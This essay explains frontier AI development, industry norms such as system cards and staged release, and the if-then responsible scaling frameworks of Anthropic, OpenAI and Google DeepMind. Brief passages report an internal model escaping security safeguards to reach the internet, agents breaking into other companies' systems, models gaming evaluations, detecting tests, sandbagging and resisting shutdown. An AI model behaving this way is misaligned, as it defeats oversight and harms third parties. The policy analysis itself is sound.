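# Alignment, industry norms and the responsible scaling of large AI models

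## Frontier models, scaling and alignment: the background

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any company has reached. "General-purpose" means one model can draft a contract, write software and operate a web browser, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. Only a few companies train such models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known American developers, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the Chinese ones.

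These developers mostly set their own safety practices. They choose which tests a model goes through, who may use it, and when to delay training. Many have published a safety framework, which describes how the company will manage severe risks as its models grow more capable. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. Governments, customers and the developers themselves disagree about how far to rely on practices that a company sets for itself and can also drop. Readers need to know how a model is made to follow this disagreement, because a promise to stop is effective only if it applies while the developer can still stop.

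### How developers make a model, and where they can stop

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides the development of a large AI model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. Pre-training is usually the most expensive stage. The developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio to a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the network makes mistakes. These connection strengths, called weights, are stored as numbers in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

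A developer can hold back before pre-training begins, when there is no new model for anyone to misuse or steal. Anthropic did this in the autumn of 2026, putting off pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay that the company first wanted better protection for its weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay (key paragraph reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company would extend the delay if its safety work fell short by January.

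Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge but unreliable behaviour. Post-training makes it usable, and much of this work is now reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. People can judge the outputs, or, for mathematics and code, a program can check whether the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so they have repeated opportunities to stop. They may need to stop because a half-trained model can already be capable enough to do damage, particularly if it works with real software tools. Lotz reported that in September 2026 OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation.

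Outsiders easily overlook developers' internal use of their own models. Staff normally work with a new model before any customer does, and sometimes the model is never released to customers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and learned of three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Developers can also set conditions on internal use. Anthropic announced in November that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that alignment, security and safety research are exempt. UNN adds that Anthropic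 had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Both steps reflect a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

AI developers can release a model to everyone or only to selected customers. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 only for organisations that had passed a verification programme or bought a particular enterprise security product. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* noted that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing,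 an ability that would also help attackers. By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further and paused general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

A developer that offers a model over the internet can still add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release), it loses these options because it cannot recall the copies.

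*International AI Safety Report 2026* itself warns that these steps overlap in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a difficulty specific to agents, which are systems that plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. Agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, and tests before deployment predict their behaviour poorly. A rule that applies only before release will therefore miss a good deal, as OpenAI's September incident illustrates.

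### Scaling and its present pace

Scaling means making models more capable by using more computing power, data and training. Until about 2024 this mostly meant larger models and longer pre-training. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps on the way to an answer. Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Three scores give a feel for the scale: GPT-4 stood at 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave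 Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November 2026. The climb from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months. A climb of the same size from there took 15. (The older scores have error margins of several points and come from a different edition of the index, so the comparison is rough.)

Bogaart and colleagues estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, so it is about two and a half times what it was a year earlier.

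METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on test scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. The Indian Express reported its finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, chiefly to researchers using models as assistants. Employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but this figure comes from informal polls and deserves little weight. The 1.9 estimate is more reliable, although it uses Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch index. If METR is right about the cause, a safety rule based only on computing power would not have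 detected the acceleration.

Two weeks later, METR published a review of public models titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The growing difficulty of measurement is a complication because most safety frameworks depend on such measurements.

No frontier AI developer is far ahead of the others. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 166 on Epoch's index, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The following month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days. In the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months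 ahead of Chinese models. With gaps this small, a six-week delay is a noticeable setback.

### Alignment and three kinds of risk

Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend, within the limits the developers set. News reports often define it more broadly. Scripps News, for instance, describes it as whether AI behaviour fits human values. The narrower sense is more useful for judging a company's practice, because a developer can at least state its intentions and test a model against them, whereas people disagree about values.

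Testing models is hard. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, which may differ from what the developer intended. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use than it was a few years ago.

Developers guard against three dangers that call for different work. One is misuse, where a person uses a model to cause harm. In a controlled test, Epoch AI had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attack the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working exploits for six versions, at about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025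 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The usual defences against misuse are refusals trained into the model, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on customers' identities.

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's model that got onto the internet is a mild case. In more serious cases during 2026, agents under test broke into other companies' systems. Checks on customers don't prevent this, since there may be no customer. The developer has to rely on aligning the model, confining it, and monitoring what it does. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back "when something looks wrong".

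Theft of a model's weights can undo much of the work against misuse. The thief gets the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or customer checks, and can probably retrain it to stop refusing requests. Preventing theft is ordinary security work on an unusual scale. UNN reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems while it held back pre-training, and Scripps News describes new computing systems that the company was setting up to protect its weights.

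No single safeguard covers every risk from frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) observed developers adopting "defence-in-depth", which layers safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. The report also identifies systemic risks, such as effects on employment and people's autonomy, that arise from the spread of AI across a whole society. One developer's safety rules can do comparatively little about these risks.

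### Who takes part, and what they want

Developers want revenue and a place at the frontier, and most also profess to want safety, but these aims conflict. Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable models so that safety work can keep up. Two months later his company listed on the Nasdaq. By the end of November investors, who had their own views on delay, valued it at around $1.3 trillion.

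Downstream users are the firms, public bodies and individuals who use a developer's model or build products on it. The trading firm Jump Trading and the cloud-storage company Box are named users of Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Downstream users want capable models at a low price and without needless refusals, and developers market their models accordingly. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor and advertised about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests. Some customers also care about safety, if only because a misbehaving agent would be operating in their own systems.

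External evaluators such as METR test models or check a developer's safety claims. They need access to unreleased models and internal data, and the freedom to publish what they find, but the developer generally sets the terms for both. Government institutes do related work with public money. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models and served as secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it has no power to forbid a release. Regulators can impose duties and penalties. They want rules they can enforce, and they would rather not tie those rules to technology that will have changed by the time they apply.

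### Why developers' own practice matters so much

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) remarks that the public has learned about the technology and its risks mainly from the companies that build it. METR's study at Anthropic was an attempt to change that, but it had limits. Anthropic let METR state its broad conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, though a company with something to hide could also make it. Pauses are similarly hard for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches, a sceptic about Anthropic's motives, asks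 how anyone outside the company would know that the delay in pre-training took place, when none of them had seen the original date.

Lawmakers are already behind, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei has a commercial stake in the law, but the mismatch in speed is real. New flagship models arrive every few weeks, so a bill that takes two years to pass will apply to models several generations newer than those its drafters had seen.

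The American federal government has so far encouraged developers to police themselves, while individual states have led on regulation. Bengio and colleagues reported at the start of 2026 that 12 companies had issued or updated safety frameworks within the previous year. Most risk management was still voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the developers' practices legal requirements.

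## What an industry norm is

An industry norm is a practice that companies keep up partly because of what they expect from one another. A developer that tests a model for an extra month may simply be careful. Its caution reflects a norm only when four conditions hold:

1. Most developers of frontier models do the same.
2. Each developer expects the others to do it.
3. Each developer believes that others expect it to do so too.
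4. A developer that breaks the practice pays some price.

### Where the conditions come from

The second and third conditions come from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), she holds that people who follow a norm have a conditional preference. They want to conform if they believe that others will conform (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think people ought to conform (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is common but is not a norm in this sense, because people would do it whatever their neighbours did.

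Suppose that a full safety report delays a model's release by a week. A developer that expects its rivals to skip the report has a reason to skip it too. If it expects them to publish, and expects trouble if it doesn't publish its own, it has a reason to accept the delay. The delay is the same in both cases, and only the developer's expectations differ. Norms are fragile because they depend on these expectations, which one prominent lapse can change for everyone.

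The fourth condition has two sources. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood argue that accountability separates norms from other social practices, because people may blame those who break a norm. The sociologist James Coleman thought that norms arise where an activity harms people who get no compensation, and that sanctions make the person responsible bear some of the consequences. Coleman's account fits AI well, because a developer that skips a test saves time while the public bears most of the added risk.

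The first condition is more open to dispute, because a norm can survive when hardly anyone is seen to follow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share their prey. If the duty to share had lapsed, they would have had no reason to hide. An industry norm protects the public only through what companies do, so the definition still needs the first condition. But when a company explains why some rule does not apply to its latest model, the explanation may be a sign that the norm still exists, as the Ik's hiding was.

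Outsiders cannot observe what a company's managers believe about their rivals, so they have to infer it from what the managers sign, how they excuse lapses and who complains. The conclusions below about the second and third conditions are therefore judgments, and some could be wrong.

### What a norm is not

A principle, such as one of Google's AI Principles, states an aim without specifying how to pursue it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists these principles beside the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that specifies which dangerous abilities staff should test for and how they should respond. A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, and Google issued four versions of this one between May 2024 and April 2026.

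A joint pledge is a promise that several companies make together, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signing a pledge does not guarantee that a company will carry it out. A 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 companies that had published a safety framework and seven signatories that had not, including Mistral, NVIDIA and Zhipu.

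A technical standard is a specification precise enough for an auditor to check. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage their AI systems. A law binds companies whether or not they agree with it. Since January 2026, for instance, California has required large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model.

None of these is a norm in itself, though any of them can help create one, because companies learn from it what to expect of each other. A list of good practices does less to create a norm. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published before its safety summit that year, listed nine practices, including model reporting and readiness to pause. Some of the practices were already in use at some companies, and others were still ideas. The government stressed that it was not "suggesting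 or mandating any particular combination", so no company could conclude that anyone expected it to follow a given practice.

### GPT-2: an experiment few others continued

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text to predict the next word. It withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recounts that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models.

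OpenAI's decision to withhold its model went against the prevailing custom. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that most work in the field was open, and that Google had published its language model BERT in full less than six months earlier. EFF also complained that OpenAI had offered only a bullet-point list of risks, and that withholding the model prevented independent researchers from studying them. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless researchers considered how people might misuse released models.

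A few others followed OpenAI's lead. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that the AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and that the academic team behind a similar model, Grover, withheld its largest versions. But other groups had already released larger models by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI finished its release schedule anyway, to provide what its *GPT-2 1.5B release* calls a "test case".

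Staged release therefore met none of the four conditions. Most developers did not do it and had little reason to expect it of each other, and there is no sign that those who released larger models suffered for doing so. If anyone broke a norm in 2019, it was OpenAI, which departed from the custom of open release and was criticized for it.

It is also unclear whether the experiment worked. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. In a later attempt in 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

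*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would deny them access next time. The board would also have made it much clearer what everyone expected of a developer.

### The 2022 deployment practices

On 2 June 2022, the developers Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published a joint statement, which OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) reproduces. They recommended that providers publish rules of use and enforce them, for example by filtering content, limiting how fast customers can send requests and approving applications before launch. They also recommended that providers evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, have diverse teams, share lessons about misuse and ensure decent conditions for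 the workers who review model outputs.

The three companies hoped others would "learn from and adopt" these principles. Alex Tamkin of Stanford and Deep Ganguli of Anthropic had already argued, in a 2021 article quoted in Slator's *Best Practices for Large Language Models 2022* (2022), that those at the cutting edge had a special responsibility to set norms.

The statement at most partly met the first condition. Its signatories drew the principles from their own experience of selling access to models, so they presumably did some of these things already. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive quotations, but did not promise in them to adopt the list. There is little evidence on the second and third conditions, because the signatories called the list preliminary and said they expected it to change significantly. The statement did not meet the fourth condition, as it contained no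 deadline, no means of checking and no penalty. An outsider can see whether a company has published rules of use, but several other items, such as "solicit broad input", were too vague for anyone to identify a breach.

### The system card

Of these cases, the system card comes closest to a real norm. It is a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, which the developer publishes with the model. It grew out of the model card, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes as a modest proposal for documentation, and Google still uses the older name. Outsiders can learn a lot from a detailed card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 includes six sets of biological tests, according to *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The outside firm SecureBio ran one of the six sets.

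By 2025 most leading American developers published such reports for most of their major models. They also had good reason to expect one another to do so, since several had promised public reporting at the White House in 2023 and again in Seoul.

The third condition is easiest to see in the excuses companies give. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google said that a model without a card was "experimental". Both companies were claiming exemptions, which makes sense only where a rule applies. Google may have relied on its exemption before. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for two smaller Gemini 2.0 models but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and explains in a footnote that Google released that model only as an experiment.

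Late or missing reports brought bad publicity, and Elon Musk's xAI, a prominent company that had lagged behind, began to publish them. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report, but two months later its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covered abuse, worrying tendencies and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) added a section on harmful manipulation and tied the tests to the company's own safety framework. The later card is weaker evidence for the norm because California's law was in force by then, and xAI may have been responding to it.

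So all four conditions hold for publishing some report on a major model. They hold much less clearly for when the report should appear and what it should contain, and Google's conduct in the spring of 2025 involved those less settled questions.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the price of a late card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Within days the company opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card once the model left its experimental phase.

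Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 22 days after the model's release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted the governance expert Kevin Bankston, who called the card "meager". On 28 April, Google replaced it with a 17-page version, in which the Future of Life Institute counted eight pages on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations.

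The missing information mattered because the model had reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, according to the May update of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google sets such thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, and it concluded that the model had not reached that level. Still, the company responded by planning more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards, and the public should not have had to wait weeks to learn of the alert.

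Google may not have broken its word as clearly as its critics suggested. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) listed three sets of promises that the missing report appeared to violate. Google called the charge inaccurate. The Seoul signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment, which Google said it had done, and to report publicly, but they had set no deadline for reporting. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the campaign group PauseAI accused Google of breaking only the spirit of the promise on testing, but of plainly breaking another promise, to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risk. Google had declined to tell journalists whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

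A company can meet the literal terms of a pledge and still break a norm, because a norm depends on what others have come to expect. By that measure, Google broke a norm. It had told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", so it knew people were waiting for one.

The breach caused Google some embarrassment. PauseAI demonstrated outside Google DeepMind's London office, and its *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls the event its biggest protest yet. The organisers had expected a little over 100 people. Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025) reported that 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" on 29 August. The number of signatories later rose to 63. Their three demands, set out in PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), were that the company treat any publicly accessible model as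 deployed, publish a timetable for safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model.

Google then named three outside testers to TIME, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitted that the UK institute had received the model only after its release. Neither Fortune nor TIME reported a fine, a lost customer or a rebuke from a rival. Rivals were in a weak position to complain, since OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool that February.

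Google did better with its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro. It published a model card in November 2025, the month of release, and a separate safety report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises what outside testers found on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, though it doesn't name most of the testers. The protest may have contributed to the improvement, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Google had signed that summer, probably had more influence.

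### How a norm can fail

The simplest failure is to follow a norm in name only. In its July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found a 22-page technical report that contained nothing on safety evaluations. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google had run its safety tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, but had published only a quick summary. Longer reports would not necessarily help, because a developer chooses its own tests and thresholds and can change them between models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not, but by then Google had revised its framework. Google argues that the revised version measures real-world harm more directly, and it may be right, but readers cannot tell how much of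 the change in results came from the model and how much from the new framework.

A norm can also spread among developers without reaching the ones that most need to follow it. METR's list of companies with a published framework included the Korean search company NAVER and the small coding start-up Magic. The Chinese developer Zhipu, one of the seven signatories without a framework, went on to make GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that built working Firefox exploits in Epoch AI's test. The first condition concerns what most developers do, but one capable developer outside the norm can cause the harm that the others are avoiding. The same problem arose on a smaller scale with GPT-2, when the Grover team's restraint did little good once others had released larger models.

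The third failure is that developers can settle on a poor practice and stay there, which is harder to notice because everyone is complying. For example, developers publish the system card when they release the model to the public, which is too late for the risks of internal use and theft. A bad norm doesn't necessarily die out because it is harmful. Bicchieri's example is corruption, which can persist even as it brings a society close to collapse.

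Part of the explanation may be that people misjudge each other. In a study by Robyn Dawes, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Managers at several AI companies might likewise prefer earlier and fuller reports but hold back because they believe the others would not join them. Nobody has published a comparable survey of AI developers, so this remains a guess. If it is correct, developers could improve the practice with little effort by telling one another what they would accept.

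## Responsible scaling as a set of if-then rules

Unlike system cards, which describe existing models, developers' safety frameworks also have to cover models that nobody has built yet. Most do this through if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model shows a specified dangerous ability, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or stop work. Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted a way to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge rapidly.

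If-then rules let a developer avoid putting strong safeguards on models too weak to need them. They also let the developer decide how to respond before a launch date and a rival's announcement make delay painful. Both advantages are lost if nobody can tell when the condition has been met.

### From a path to harm to a decision

A developer begins by describing a path to severe harm, which specialists call a threat model. In the usual threat model for biological weapons, someone with a little scientific training wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical skill. An AI model that supplied that skill would remove the obstacle.

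Developers have to choose which dangers to cover. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a danger becomes a "Tracked Category" only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the model to the harm, and testers must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

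Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. Nuclear weapons do not, and neither does a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI studies both but has set no thresholds for them. A company can reasonably want to be able to measure a danger before writing a rule about it, but the lack of a test does not make the danger smaller.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each of its main capability thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along a given path. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold at significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Neither company quantifies "meaningful"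 or "significant".

The developer then tests the model. Testers try to draw out everything it can do, for instance by connecting it to tools and giving it more time to compute, because an attacker may work harder than the developer's staff did to get dangerous help from it. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning. A model may also do worse on a test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI suspects this, it may assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability.

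Models improve between tests, so developers need a safety margin. Google's alert thresholds provide one by flagging a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale, but the company found that it could not predict that far ahead with confidence using its methods.

The "then" part of the rule names the safeguards. Some limit what customers can get from the model, and others protect its weights from theft. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of weights from level 1 to level 5. Google, which has adopted these grades, recommends an enhanced level 2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Level 5 is meant to stop the most capable states, and Anthropic quotes RAND's view that it is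 "currently not possible".

In all three companies, insiders judge whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Both bodies must approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what rivals' models already create.

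Anthropic requires an outside review of its risk report only if the Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block a release. Google refers only to an "appropriate governance function". An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the company's new governance section thin and finds limited external accountability.

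The last part of each rule is what the company does if the safeguards are missing. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google will not release a model outside the company until its internal reviewers accept the remaining risk, but it lets development continue without the safeguards intended for users. Anthropic used to make the broadest promise. The executive summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, its promise to delay has depended partly on what rivals do.

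### Three frameworks side by side

The table compares the latest published versions. OpenAI's is the oldest, but in a separate document on legal compliance issued in May 2026, the company described its Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A "safety case" in the table is an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
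|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| **Thresholds** | Helping people with basic training make known weapons; replacing scarce experts on novel ones; plausible ability to commit irreversible sabotage; replacing research staff or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: large increase in an existing danger. Critical: a new kind of danger without precedent | Critical levels for severe harm; lower "tracked" levels for significant harm in some areas; alert thresholds as early warning |
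| **Safeguards** | Filters, vetted access and security controls for weapons risks; monitoring of internal AI development; a risk report every three to six months | High: security controls, plus protection against misuse for biology and cyber. Critical: not specified in this version | Protections against misuse or misalignment; a safety case at critical levels; recommended security levels from 2+ to 4 |
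| **Stopping rule** | Promises to delay in certain competitive situations, such as a clear lead; otherwise free to pause but not bound to | High: no deployment until safeguards suffice. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No external release until internal reviewers accept the remaining risk; development continues if they find security adequate |

The frameworks look most alike on biology and least alike on AI that speeds up AI research. One of Anthropic's tests for that threshold is whether the pace of progress has doubled, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. In the company's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic adds that making researchers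 twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold, at the Critical level, is either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model developed in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's lower research threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure. The three companies have therefore made different commitments on automated research. A developer moving at three times its old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold and stay well under OpenAI's speed threshold, but it would be unclear whether it had crossed Google's.

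Anthropic's framework also has a gap on cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for them, but none of Anthropic's four current thresholds covers them directly. Anthropic still restricts access to models with strong cyber abilities, as it did with Claude Mythos 5.2, but not under a published threshold. Anyone who judged the company only by its framework would therefore underestimate its caution on cyberattacks, and would have no promise to hold it to if that caution lapsed.

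Even a detailed threshold may commit a company to little if the required safeguards are loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 version as clearer than its predecessor, but criticizes OpenAI for not saying how much assurance it needed that a safeguard worked. Google may accept weaker security than it recommends if, for example, the protection matches what other companies apply to similar models.

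### How the idea spread

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a beta version of its framework, which it called a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind was the third company to adopt one, on 17 May 2024 (Google DeepMind, *The Frontier Safety Framework*).

Anthropic counts this as a success for its own policy because both rivals, it says, adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. That is a little generous, since Google took eight, and the order of events alone does not show who influenced whom. But the later documents contain some direct evidence of borrowing. OpenAI noted in 2025 that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that the framework from Meta, which had adopted one later than OpenAI, had informed its criteria for choosing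 risks. Google lists papers by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government among its references.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks, until then the practice of three companies. Four more signed later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published one, including NVIDIA. Six signatories had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

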